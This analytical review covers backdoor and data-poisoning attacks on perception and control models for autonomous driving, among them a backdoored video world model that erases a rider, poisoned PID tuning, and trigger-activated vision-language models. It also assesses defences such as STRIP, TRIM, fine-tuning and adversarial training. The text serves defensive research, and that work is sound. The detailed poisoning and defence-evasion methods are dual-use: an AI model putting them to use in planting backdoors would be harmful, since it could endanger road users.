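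The clearest contrary statement from a supplier comes from Alexis Lluis Gomez, who leads image signal processor design at the chip designer Arm. Gomez told AutoSens, a conference series on vehicle sensing, that Arm's "differentiable" processor "will not itself be installed in production vehicles". The processor is a software model of conventional hardware that developers connect to a detector during training. They adjust settings such as the tone curve, denoising and sharpening until the detector makes fewer errors, then copy the settings to the hardware in the car. Gomez expects the first chips in 2027. VeriSilicon (2025) announced a tool that also tunes such settings automatically, for autonomous driving among other uses.

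A processor of this kind gives an attacker much less control over the image. Gomez notes that it has far fewer parameters than a neural network, and no combination of tone curve and sharpening can replace a pedestrian with a plausible view of the street. An attacker who poisoned the pictures used for tuning might produce settings that make dark clothes harder to see at night, but those settings would apply to every night-time picture, with or without a trigger.

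Another obstacle is that, according to *FreqAdapt* (2026), neural image signal processors are often too large and slow for devices with limited computing power. But small restoration networks exist. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) tested a deraining network with 0.72 million parameters on 2,496 real rainy driving scenes. A detector did slightly better on this network's output than on the output of one 32 times as large.

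### Does restoring the picture help the detector?

*Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) ran a YOLOv11 detector on rainy street scenes before and after removing the rain, and the share of vehicles it found rose from 54% to 90%. The rain was artificially added to KITTI, a driving dataset that contains only clear weather, so the gain in real rain could be smaller. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) found a similar benefit in remote sensing images, where restoration recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that a detector trained on clean images had lost to the degradation.

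The usual alternative is to train the detector on images of bad weather. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) concludes from earlier research that restoring images first generally works less well, largely because restoration may alter their original features. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which restored images did not necessarily give the best detection. Panwar and colleagues' results with a fog-trained detector are consistent with these findings.

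A carmaker that can retrain its detector therefore has little reason to add a restoration network. A carmaker might still want one if it buys a finished detector or if its customers view the image on a screen. Gomez adds that a detector may work better with less denoising than a human viewer would prefer, which is another reason not to feed it heavily restored images.

### A rider who vanishes from the predicted road

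The most direct evidence about driving comes from an attack on a different kind of network, a video world model, which is a generative model that predicts the next frames of a scene. Some experimental driving systems plan their route from these predictions. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in VaViM, a published world model. VaViM feeds VaVAM, an action module that outputs waypoints, the positions the car should drive through.

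The attacker in this study can only add clips to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the world model. Each clip has eight frames from a car's front camera, and the model learns to predict the last four from the first four. Shuai and colleagues inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. The rider grows from frame to frame as he approaches, and his lighting and reflections match the weather. Since he was never in the original recording, the last four frames show an empty road, and the model learns that such a rider disappears. Zhu and colleagues used the same method to erase the person in the cloak.

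VaViM turns each frame into a series of tokens $q_i$ and predicts each one from those before it. Shuai and colleagues kept the ordinary training loss,

$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{future}}\log P_\theta(q_i\mid q_{<i}),$$

which covers only the tokens of the future frames, so the attacker needs no control over the training program. After fine-tuning, they froze the world model and trained the action module on clean recordings with the correct trajectories.

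The rider counted as erased if he was missing from all four predicted frames, and the driving counted as unsafe if the module drove on when the car should have slowed down, yielded or stopped. The table gives the results on triggered clips for two poisoning rates and for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Some tests used only clips that showed the rider in all four context frames, while others also included clips that showed him in only some.

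| Fine-tuning data | Context frames with the rider | Rider erased (%) | Unsafe driving (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Clean | Some or all | 11.3 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 2.5% poisoned | All four | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 2.5% poisoned | Some or all | 77.6 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| 5% poisoned | All four | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| 5% poisoned | Some or all | 78.4 | 75.3 | 64.8 |

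Without a trigger, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one. Their predicted frames had an FID of about 23, against 29.5 for the clean model, and their waypoints were closer to the recorded trajectories. A developer comparing the models on these scores would have picked a poisoned one.

Shuai and colleagues attribute the unsafe driving to the erasure: the module drives on because the predicted road looks clear. The results with 2.5% poisoning don't fully fit this explanation. The rider stayed in the prediction in 13.8% of clips (100 − 86.2), and the module drove unsafely without erasure in the same share of clips (83.8 − 70.0). It therefore drove unsafely every time the rider remained in the predicted frames, compared with about 6% of such cases with the clean model. A likely reason is that the action module uses the world model's internal features rather than the finished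 frames. The backdoor may have removed the danger from those features even when part of the rider was still visible in the picture. If so, a safety monitor that only checks the predicted video for missing people would overlook some dangerous cases.

### How far the BadDreamer result reaches

Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one type of trigger, and they explicitly make no claim that the result holds for other world models, systems with several sensors or closed-loop planners. They call the trigger physical, but they edited the rider into recorded images and did not film one on the road.

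The size of the test set is also unclear. The paper's audit lists 28 validation windows for the 5% setting, but neither 92.5% nor 86.2% corresponds to a whole number of windows out of 28. Eight of the nine percentages for the full trigger would correspond to whole numbers out of 80. If there were 80 independent windows, the true rate for the 86.2% result would probably lie between 77% and 92%.

The windows may be far from independent. The 1,500 edited training frames make 375 runs of four and produced 2,613 training windows. That is almost exactly seven per run, which is also the number of ways a four-frame context can overlap a run of four edited frames. If the researchers cut the validation windows in the same way, all 28 came from just four inserted riders. The gap between 12.5% and 86.2% is too large to dismiss, but it might be based on only a handful of scenes.

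The tests were open-loop, meaning they compared the predicted waypoints with what the car should have done but never used them to steer a vehicle. A real car that failed to brake at first might still brake a moment later, when the rider is closer. The rule for unsafe driving is also loose. The paper counts a trajectory as continuing forward if its last point is at least 1.0 ahead, presumably in metres. A car at 30 km/h needs about 5 metres to stop even under hard braking, so the rule could count an emergency stop as unsafe. It could also count a swerve to the left as unsafe, although the paper shows such a swerve as the clean system's safe response.

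Good open-loop scores on clean recordings are weak evidence of how a planner handles danger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety2Drive* that 75% of the validation set of nuScenes, the collection used here, is straight driving without interaction with other traffic, so a planner that always drives straight would do well on most of it.

The backdoor also reacted to things that resemble the trigger. Both erasure and unsafe driving occurred in 24.6% of clips with a rider in blue clothes and 31.4% of clips with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues take these rates as evidence that the trigger is specific, since they are far below 86.2%. But the rates are about twice the clean model's rate for the yellow rider, so a developer who counted how often ordinary cyclists vanish from the predictions might notice something wrong.

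BadDreamer leaves the rider in the camera picture, so an ordinary detector running on that picture could find him and stop the car. If a backdoored restoration network erased him first, both the detector and the planner would receive a picture of an empty street, where driving on is the correct response. The attack would therefore not need a learned link between the false picture and unsafe driving. Research has yet to show that a restoration backdoor can keep someone erased as the car approaches, and that no other system in the car would detect the person.

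### Why more frames may not help

A camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, so an occasional miss is harmless. If a backdoor hid the pedestrian in 80% of frames and the misses were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row would be $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers less than 5 metres.

That car needs about 21 metres to stop if it reacts within half a second and brakes hard. If the pedestrian comes into view at 60 metres, the camera takes about 85 frames before it is too late to stop. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of them would be less than one in a hundred million, and the backdoor would hardly matter.

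But a trigger on someone's clothes is there in every frame, and whatever made the backdoor work in one frame usually persists into the next. Let $p$ be the miss rate within one encounter, which varies with the light, the pedestrian's posture and the background. The probability of ten misses in a row is then

$$\mathbb{E}[p^{10}]\ge(\mathbb{E}[p])^{10}.$$

If the backdoor causes a miss in every frame in half of the encounters and in 60% of frames in the other half, the average miss rate is still 80%, but ten misses in a row happen in just over half of all encounters. Extra frames help only in the encounters where the backdoor sometimes fails.

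The experiments provide some evidence that misses are correlated across frames. With the full training loss, Zhu and colleagues' networks hid the cloaked person from the detector in every test frame. In BadDreamer, erasure was more frequent when the rider appeared in every context frame, so longer exposure to the trigger helped the attacker.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, show that a false input can mislead a car for much longer than a few frames. Their attack, JackZebra, needs no backdoor in the victim's driving model. A car with a large screen on its rear drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns that make the model turn or go straight. In a closed-loop simulation, where the model's driving changed what it saw next, the attack led the victim to a false destination on 34 of 39 routes.

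However, JackZebra achieved this persistence by using a camera on the attacking car to monitor the victim's response and changing the pattern when the victim didn't turn enough. A printed cloak can't adapt in this way. Ma and colleagues' T-shirt trigger was also sensitive to distance and lighting, which both change as a car approaches, so the misses probably won't be perfectly correlated. Zhu and colleagues took their still photographs of the cloak from at most 15 metres, but the car in the example has to start reacting at 21 metres, so their tests don't show whether the cloak works at that distance.

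A tracking program, which links detections of the same object over time, can compensate for short gaps in detection. If the detector found the pedestrian at 50 metres and then lost them, the tracker could keep predicting their position for a while, but it cannot do this for a pedestrian the detector has never found.

### Lidar, radar, maps and emergency braking

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and doesn't use the camera's picture, so a restoration backdoor can't remove a person from its data. How much lidar helps depends on how well it works in the weather that restoration networks are installed to handle. Li and colleagues tested a camera detector (YOLOv5) and a lidar detector (PointPillars) in a driving simulator with artificial snow, rain and fog. The table gives their detection scores in three of the six scenarios, and higher scores are better. Each detector's scores are best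 compared with its own score in clear conditions.

| Scenario | Sensor | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Camera | 0.883 | 0.072 | 0.306 | 0.285 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Lidar | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.254 |
| Stationary obstacle | Camera | 0.770 | 0.113 | 0.087 | 0.266 |
| Stationary obstacle | Lidar | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Car ahead leaving the lane | Camera | 0.924 | 0.158 | 0.540 | 0.558 |
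| Car ahead leaving the lane | Lidar | 0.909 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.636 |

Snow and rain don't change lidar's score for detecting the pedestrian, so in those conditions lidar would be a good safeguard if an attack erased the pedestrian from the camera image. Fog cuts that score by more than half, and lidar does poorly with the stationary obstacle in both rain and fog. These results come from a simulation with one detector per sensor, and the artificial fog may affect lidar differently from real fog.

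In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) used data recorded in real bad weather to test detectors with one or two types of sensor. They found that a detector that does well in clear weather may not cope with worse conditions, and that those with two types of sensor have their own limits.

The effect of an altered image depends heavily on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a backdoor has erased a pedestrian from the camera's picture and the lidar detector misses a pedestrian 20% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, it fails to brake for the pedestrian in 20% of cases. If it requires both to agree, it never brakes for the pedestrian. But a car that brakes when either sensor reports someone also brakes for the false alarms of both, so its makers have a reason to require agreement.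 That requirement makes it harder for an attacker to make the car brake for false objects, like those that Jiang and colleagues' denoiser produced.

Some systems that seem to be backups rely on the same altered image. Arm's *The Future of the AI-Defined Vehicle* describes one image signal processor for uses from rear-view cameras to automatic emergency braking. If a network with a backdoor did that processor's work, a camera-based emergency brake would miss the same hazards as the planner. Adding cameras may not help. VeriSilicon (2026) announced a processor design for driver assistance and autonomous driving that handles up to 16 image sensors, so a single fault there could affect the images from all of a car's cameras.

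An emergency brake that uses radar would not have this weakness, because radar detects objects by their radio echoes, but radar cannot read a stop sign. A car could use a stored map to detect that a permanent sign is missing from the image, but the map would not show a temporary sign at roadworks or a pedestrian. These are inferences from how radar and maps work. BadDreamer used only a front camera and did not test them.

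In a car with driver assistance, the driver is a further safeguard, because a backdoor in the image signal processor does not change the view through the windscreen. It could, however, erase a child from the rear-view camera's picture. A driverless taxi lacks this safeguard, and Sun and colleagues point out that even its passengers may not notice that it has left the intended route.

### Backdoors in other parts of the vehicle

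The camera's picture can be entirely correct and the car can still crash because of a backdoor elsewhere. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, attack the controller that turns a plan into throttle, braking and steering. A common type computes its command from three terms:

$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\,T_s+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

In adaptive cruise control, $e_k$ is the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead, and $T_s$ is the time between measurements. Engineers tune the three numbers $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ on recorded driving data. The attacker alters the recordings so that the tuned controller strongly amplifies oscillations at one frequency. A car in front triggers the backdoor by speeding up and slowing down at that frequency, and the responses of the victim's car grow until it crashes.

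In the cruise control tests, the attack caused a crash every time with the backdoor and never without it. In the lane-keeping tests, patches on the road disturbed the car's estimate of its position in the lane, and 62% of the car ended up in the opposing lane. A program that searches for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials. BADControl is stronger evidence of harm than BadDreamer because it measured what the vehicle did. It also shows that a backdoor can fit into very few parameters, so a conventional image signal processor isn't necessarily safe just because it has few settings. Those settings are safer mainly because they can't generate a false scene.

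*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) hides a backdoor in a SuperNet, a network containing up to $10^{19}$ smaller networks that share weights. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a fast one in sunshine. The attack makes only the subnetworks near a chosen one respond to the trigger, and the trigger then succeeds about 99% of the time. If the backdoor targeted the storm subnetwork, the car might pass every test on a sunny day. This scenario is hypothetical, since the experiments used image classifiers for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 and involved no vehicle.

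Oygenblik and colleagues calculate that a defender has to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. Georgia Tech's press release calls such a search infeasible, which seems too pessimistic. If one subnetwork in 66 carries the backdoor, a random sample of about 200 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Testing that many is practical for a small classifier, as long as the defender has a test that recognises the backdoor once it is active.

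Attackers can use other triggers and cause other kinds of harm in vision-language models that answer questions about the road. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained DriveVLM to give a harmful answer only when the image contains certain graffiti and the question is in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. On the larger of two versions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, with no false activations. Requiring both triggers makes accidental discovery unlikely, but it also means an attacker must change the language of the question as well as paint the graffiti.

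*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to delay the model's answer. When a faint reflection appears in the front camera's picture, the model begins its answer with an irrelevant story or an update notice. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. A model that writes 177 words about an ordinary picture is already too slow to decide when to brake, so the extra delay matters less than it might seem.

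None of these attacks involves a restoration network, but Safety2Drive would make it easier to run a closed-loop test of one that does. It contains 70 driving scenarios based on official test rules and lets researchers add bad weather and backdoor attacks. A researcher could put a backdoored deraining network between the simulated camera and the detector, then count collisions with and without the trigger.

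### Would anyone recognise a real case?

All the failures described above happened in experiments, which can't show whether a backdoor has already caused a crash on the road. BadDreamer describes no real accident of this kind. Oygenblik and colleagues consider a poisoned download, a malicious employee or malware on a training server realistic ways to plant a backdoor. They note that there are no documented cases in federated learning, in which many devices contribute updates to a shared model.

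An investigator could easily blame such a crash on an ordinary perception error, because cameras and detectors sometimes miss people even without an attack. The restored video would show an empty road, but lidar data or the raw sensor readings could reveal that someone was there. To show that a backdoor was responsible, the investigator would have to run the car's copy of the network and a trusted copy on the raw readings and compare the results.

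## Which defences work?

Most tests of defences on backdoored restoration networks come from papers that present attacks. The table lists the main ones.

| Defence | Tested by | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training inputs (bit depth, JPEG) | *BadSR* | Five super-resolution networks | Attack usually still worked |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Jiang and colleagues | Five denoisers | Backdoor intact |
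| Fine-pruning | Song and colleagues | One face restoration network | Restoration collapsed first |
| Searching for the trigger | Zhu and colleagues | Networks that erase a cloaked person or a stop sign | Partly feasible |
| Changing the inputs in use (bit depth, compression) | Jiang and colleagues | Denoisers | Backdoor survived |
| STRIP | Jiang and colleagues; Song and colleagues | One denoiser; six face restoration networks | Little or no detection |
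| Adversarial training of the downstream model | Jiang and colleagues | Three classifiers and three detectors behind five denoisers | Fewer errors |

These results may understate how well defences work, because researchers who present an attack have little reason to tune a defence until it works. They may also overstate it, because Jiang and colleagues, *BadSR* and Song and colleagues did not train their backdoors to survive any particular defence. An attacker who knew which defence the developer planned to use might do better.

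### Searching for a trigger when the output is a picture

Neural Cleanse, a tool that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a classifier's trigger by working backwards from each class. For class $c$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the classifier $C$ assign many different pictures to that class:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x \ell\bigl(c,\;C((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

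The loss $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from class $c$, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making a normal classifier label every picture as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the pictures. If a sticker-sized patch is enough for one class, while all the others need far larger changes, that class is probably the attacker's target.

A developer can repeat the Neural Cleanse search for each class, even if there are a thousand. A restoration network has no classes, so the developer would have to guess the attacker's target image from all possible images. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider Neural Cleanse not directly applicable. They say the same of Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among training examples with the same label.

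The developer can still search for any pattern that changes the output a lot, as described earlier. Zhu and colleagues search for something more specific. Their backdoors replace an object with its surroundings, so they treat the search for the trigger as an inpainting problem, and they describe the resulting defence as partly feasible. One could write such a search as

$$\min_p\;\sum_x \lVert F(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m)-F(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

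This formula is an illustration and may differ from the paper's. The search is for a pattern that the network $F$ removes from every scene $x$. A clean network keeps the pattern, so its outputs with and without it differ greatly, while a backdoored network removes the pattern if it is the trigger. The scenes have to vary, because a plain grey patch would hardly change a picture of a foggy street. The search would also miss a backdoor that outputs a bug or adds a faint disturbance, since neither removes anything from the scene.

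### Before training

A cryptographic hash shows whether a downloaded dataset is identical to the one its creators published. It detects an altered copy on another website, but not image pairs that someone changed before publication.

Developers can't use the remedy described earlier, making new inputs from the ground truths, when the training pairs are real rainy and dry photographs. They could instead run an object detector on both photographs in each pair and inspect any pair in which it finds an object in only one. This check is untested, but it should find pairs like those that teach a network to erase a cloaked person. There would be false alarms because rain also hides some objects. If the detector flagged 1% of the 13,712 deraining pairs that Gao and colleagues used, developers would have a manageable 137 pairs to inspect.

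Existing tools for cleaning classifier datasets are less useful for restoration data. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) mentions methods that group examples by a network's activations, or that check whether a picture matches its description. A restoration pair has no description to check.

*BadSR* tested whether processing the training inputs would destroy its trigger. It reduced the bit depth of every low-resolution image in the poisoned dataset before training, which rounds the pixels to a coarser brightness scale. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every network, compared with 81% to 90% without the defence. JPEG compression lowered the success rate gradually as image quality fell, with a large drop on ESRGAN. Neither defence changes the ground truths, which still carry the attacker's alterations, so a network can still learn when to reproduce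 them if some sign of the trigger remains in the inputs.

A fall in PSNR means worse restoration, so it is a drawback of a defence. Under the paper's criteria, however, a fall in both PSNR and the attack success rate would count as evidence that the defence works.

Compression does more damage to many triggers from classifier research. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that compressing poisoned images more strongly substantially reduced the attacks' success. These triggers are often invisible because they consist of very fine detail, which compression tends to discard.

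Li and colleagues then show how an attacker can prepare for this. Some image formats let the sender spend more data on chosen regions. The attacker can direct that extra data to where the trigger is, using a mask based on the difference between the clean picture $x$ and the triggered picture $x_p$:

$$M=\mathrm{Norm}\bigl(\mathrm{Mean}\,|x-x_p|\bigr)$$

Mean averages over the three colours, and Norm rescales the result to the range 0 to 1. This method restores existing triggers when the attacker uses a neural compression network. A second method, which also works with traditional formats, compresses poisoned pictures unevenly and ordinary ones evenly, so the uneven loss of detail becomes the trigger. With both methods, the developer opens the files with a normal decoder.

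These experiments used classifiers, and the attacker controlled the compression. A developer might still destroy the trigger by decompressing the images and recompressing them all with the same settings. But this would be a problem for a denoising dataset, because compression also changes the noise that the network has to learn to remove.

### On the finished network

The obvious defence for a network from an untrusted supplier is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on clean pairs. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored denoisers on 10% of the original training data, probably about 40 pictures, judging by the dataset's name (Color400). After 50 passes over these pictures, the denoisers still turned triggered images into the bug, with an SSIM between 0.9980 and 0.9994. Their restoration of images without the trigger hardly changed either.

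The gradients explain this result. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean pictures changes the backdoor loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_m,$$

where $g_m$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the main loss and the backdoor loss. The attacker has already trained the network to do well on both, so both gradients are small and their product is smaller still. The clean pictures contain no trigger, so nothing in them penalises the bug. Jiang and colleagues do not report the learning rate they used for fine-tuning. A higher one might have disturbed the backdoor more, probably at some cost to clean restoration.

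If developers could find the trigger, which is the difficult part, they could add it to clean pictures and train the network to restore those pictures properly. This should work much better, since Song and colleagues used the same method to train their networks to ignore decoy triggers.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, assuming that the backdoor relies on them. Song and colleagues tried it on HiFaceGAN, a face restoration network. Clean performance was stable until they had removed about 60% of the neurons, then collapsed at 70% to 80%. The attack success rate rose as the network failed, because its outputs became blurry and the attack's target is a blurred face. They acknowledge that HiFaceGAN is very sensitive to pruning. With a different target, such as a bug, the same test might have shown whether pruning harms the backdoor or the restoration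 first.

Weight inspection in *TrojanMaxxing* gave the most encouraging result on finished models, but the backdoors it tested were made by editing a small share of the weights. Training a backdoor into a restoration network may slightly change nearly all of its weights, which could be harder to spot.

### While the system is running

Developers can also process each picture before it reaches the restoration network, for example by reducing its bit depth. A depth of 4 bits leaves 16 brightness levels, 17 points apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The trigger that Jiang and colleagues used changes a pixel by up to 15 points. A change of 15 points moves a pixel to the next level in about 88% of cases (15/17) and disappears in the rest, so most of the pattern gets through. With a trigger of 4 points, only about 24% of the pixels would move to the next level.

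Jiang and colleagues found that the attack stayed effective as they lowered the bit depth. In their experiment with a hidden picture of text, which uses the same kind of backdoor, the SSIM between the recovered picture and the original was 0.9887 without any processing, 0.9813 at 4 bits, and 0.9415 with the strongest compression they tried. In the main denoising tests, compression harmed clean restoration more than it harmed the attack, so a developer relying on compression would ruin the denoiser before removing the backdoor.

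STRIP checks individual pictures for a trigger instead of trying to disable it. It mixes each incoming picture with many clean ones and runs every mixture through the model. In a backdoored classifier, a robust trigger such as a sticker still works after mixing, so the predicted class stays the same, whereas the predictions for a clean picture vary.

Jiang and colleagues adapted STRIP to image restoration by mixing each input with 400 clean images and using LPIPS to measure how much the outputs differed. The method relies on a triggered image producing the backdoor's effect in every mixture. On the DPIR denoiser, however, clean and triggered images gave very similar results because the mixing destroyed the trigger. Mixing two images with equal weight shrinks a trigger's change of 15 levels to 7.5, and the second image adds its own detail. The study tested only this trigger, and a visible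 patch might have survived.

Song and colleagues tested STRIP on six face restoration networks, using 2,000 clean images. On HiFaceGAN, the example they discuss, only one of the four triggers, ISSBA, gave even a slight sign of a backdoor. STRIP failed here for a different reason. The attack's target is a blurred copy of the input, so the output changes with every mixture even when the backdoor is active. A network that erases people should evade STRIP in the same way, because it fills each gap to match the surroundings. STRIP also takes a lot of computation. With 400 mixtures per picture, a camera that takes 30 frames per second would need 12,000 extra restorations every second.

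Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy try to find the trigger in the picture and remove it. Their method, TRIM, divides the picture into regions and skips any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these are probably the main object or the background. It replaces the remaining regions one at a time with invented content and runs the classifier on each version. If replacing a region changes the classifier's answer, TRIM treats that region as a likely trigger. It then paints over all the likely triggers and runs the classifier once more. The defender needs neither the model's weights nor any clean data.

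On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten ImageNet categories, attack success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. TRIM did worst against a trigger that varies with each picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. In four further tests, the false positive rate was 2.9% to 6.2%. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 5% would cause three false alarms every two seconds.

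All these tests used classifiers. For a restoration network, TRIM would need another signal, such as a change in the output far from the region it replaced. If covering a small coloured square makes a missing stop sign reappear, the square is clearly suspicious. But TRIM couldn't isolate a faint trigger that covers the whole picture, and its main tests used triggers of only 3 by 3 pixels. If the trigger is a cloak worn by a person, TRIM would make matters worse, because painting over the cloak with plausible background would erase the person from the picture, as the attacker wants.

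TRIM is also too slow for video. It finds about 50 regions in an ImageNet picture, and inpainting them with the most realistic fill takes about 7 seconds. (The paper also gives 5.9 seconds for a single region, which would mean about five minutes per picture.) Simpler inpainting takes about 0.02 seconds per region and a classifier run up to 0.04 seconds, so 50 regions would still take about 3 seconds. TRIM stores the regions it has already checked, and after 1,000 pictures it had to inpaint only 28% of regions, but this is still too slow for a camera that takes a new frame every 0.03 seconds.

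### Training the downstream model to resist

Adversarial training prepares a classifier or detector for misleading patterns by including them in its training. For each picture, the procedure looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ that harms the model most and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to cope with it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(y,\;C_\theta(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

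Here $y$ is the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues used 10 search steps and a limit $\epsilon$ of 4 brightness levels. The table gives attack success rates averaged over their five backdoored denoisers.

| Downstream model | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 classifier | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| VGG19 classifier | 82.0 | 43.8 |
| MobileNetV2 classifier | 75.0 | 40.6 |
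| YOLOv3 detector, MobileNetv2 | 83.4 | 58.8 |
| YOLOv3 detector, Darknet53 | 80.3 | 53.5 |
| YOLOv3 detector, EfficientNet | 70.0 | 47.4 |

The defence cut attack success by about half for the classifiers and by about a third for the detectors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that patterns made against detectors transfer better to other models. On clean pictures, the defence lowered classification accuracy by about 2.8% and the detectors' mean average precision by about 3.1%.

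The defence may protect classifiers better than these numbers suggest. If adversarial training raised ResNet50's error rate on clean pictures by 2.8 percentage points, the rate would be about 32% when a backdoored denoiser processes the pictures first. It is unclear whether the attack success rate counts every wrong answer. If it does, the trigger would add only about 5 points to the error rate for ResNet50 and VGG19 and 2 for MobileNetV2.

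The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence, since they made the misleading pattern using an ordinary ResNet152. A pattern made using an adversarially trained surrogate might transfer better. Adversarial training can't help if the restoration network has replaced a pedestrian with an empty street, because the pedestrian is no longer in the image to be detected.

### Defences for generative models

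*Elijah*, by An, Chou and colleagues (2023), defends diffusion models against backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise, as in BadDiffusion. These attacks only work if noise shifted towards the trigger stays shifted from one step to the next. *Elijah* searches for a pattern that the model preserves in this way, generates images from noise containing it, and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. To remove the backdoor, it trains the model to treat the shifted noise like ordinary noise. An and colleagues tested hundreds of models and report a detection accuracy close to 100%. The removal step almost eliminated the backdoor's effect and only slightly reduced the models' quality.

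*Elijah* searches for triggers in a diffusion model's starting noise, so it would probably miss a backdoor in a model that restores camera images, where the trigger would be in the degraded image. A version for restoration models would need to search the degraded image instead.

*BlackMirror* detects backdoors in text-to-image models without access to their weights. It looks for content in a generated picture that doesn't match the prompt, then checks whether the same mismatch recurs with other prompts, so it suits attacks that change one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A restoration network has no prompt, but the degraded picture also determines what the output should contain.

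### Comparing the picture before and after restoration

Running the detector on the picture before and after restoration doesn't require knowing the trigger. In the videos by Zhu and colleagues, this check would have exposed the attack in most frames, if the detector can handle the noise in unrestored pictures.

Comparing detections before and after restoration doubles the detector's work, and the system has to keep the unrestored picture until the comparison is done. The check would also cause false alarms, because a detector sometimes mistakes a grainy shape for a person and correctly drops it after restoration. The system could reduce these alarms by waiting until an object has been missing for ten frames (a third of a second), but some would remain because a shape that misleads the detector in one frame often does so in the next.

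Denoising allows a simpler check that needs no detector. The noise in neighbouring pixels mostly cancels out when one averages them, so the average brightness of a small block should be nearly the same before and after denoising. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels, the average over a block of 16 by 16 pixels varies by only

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{256}}\approx1.6\text{ levels}.$$

Erasing a pedestrian who differs from the background by 50 levels changes the average of any block inside the figure by about 50. Comparing block averages in the input and output would clearly reveal the erasure, even for a pedestrian in dark clothes at night who differs by 20 levels. For super-resolution, the equivalent check is to shrink the output and compare it with the input.

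This check needs testing on real denoisers, which also change each block's average brightness slightly, especially near edges. It doesn't suit deraining or dehazing, because removing rain or haze is supposed to change the brightness. It would also miss a faint pattern whose bright and dark pixels cancel out within each block, which adversarial training is meant to resist.

### A second restoration network or another sensor

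A system could run a second restoration network from a different supplier and compare the two outputs. This takes about twice as much computing, and it only helps if the backdoor is not in both networks. Choosing a different architecture is not enough to ensure that, because *BadSR*'s poisoned dataset, made with a single surrogate, planted a working backdoor in all five architectures tested. Two suppliers who trained on the same download could therefore sell networks that respond to the same trigger. A conventional denoiser with no trained weights would be safer to compare against, even if its pictures are worse.

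Two networks' outputs also differ for harmless reasons. Generative networks generate different leaves for the same tree, so comparing pixels would raise constant false alarms. Comparing the detected objects should work better. When the outputs differ about a pedestrian, the system still has to decide which to use, and the unrestored image is the natural one to check. Lidar or radar can provide a check that doesn't depend on the camera, with the limits in bad weather described earlier.

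None of the studies discussed here tests these comparisons on a backdoored restoration network. The comparisons should be harder to evade than a search for triggers, because the attacker wants to change what the picture shows. An attacker who knew about the comparisons could still try to also hide the person from the detector in the unrestored picture, for example with an adversarial pattern on the same clothes.

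The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the system does with them. A car's camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a check that wrongly flags one frame in 100,000 gives about one false alarm an hour. That would be far too many if the car braked hard each time, but no problem if it only saved the raw sensor readings for investigators.

### What the rules ask of suppliers

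UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU, Japan and others apply to new vehicles, makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for cybersecurity and requires it to pass its duties on to suppliers by contract. To get a new model approved, the manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and must test whether its security measures work. The regulation's list of threats includes parts or supplies compromised to allow an attack on the vehicle. A backdoored restoration network fits this description, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for finding one.

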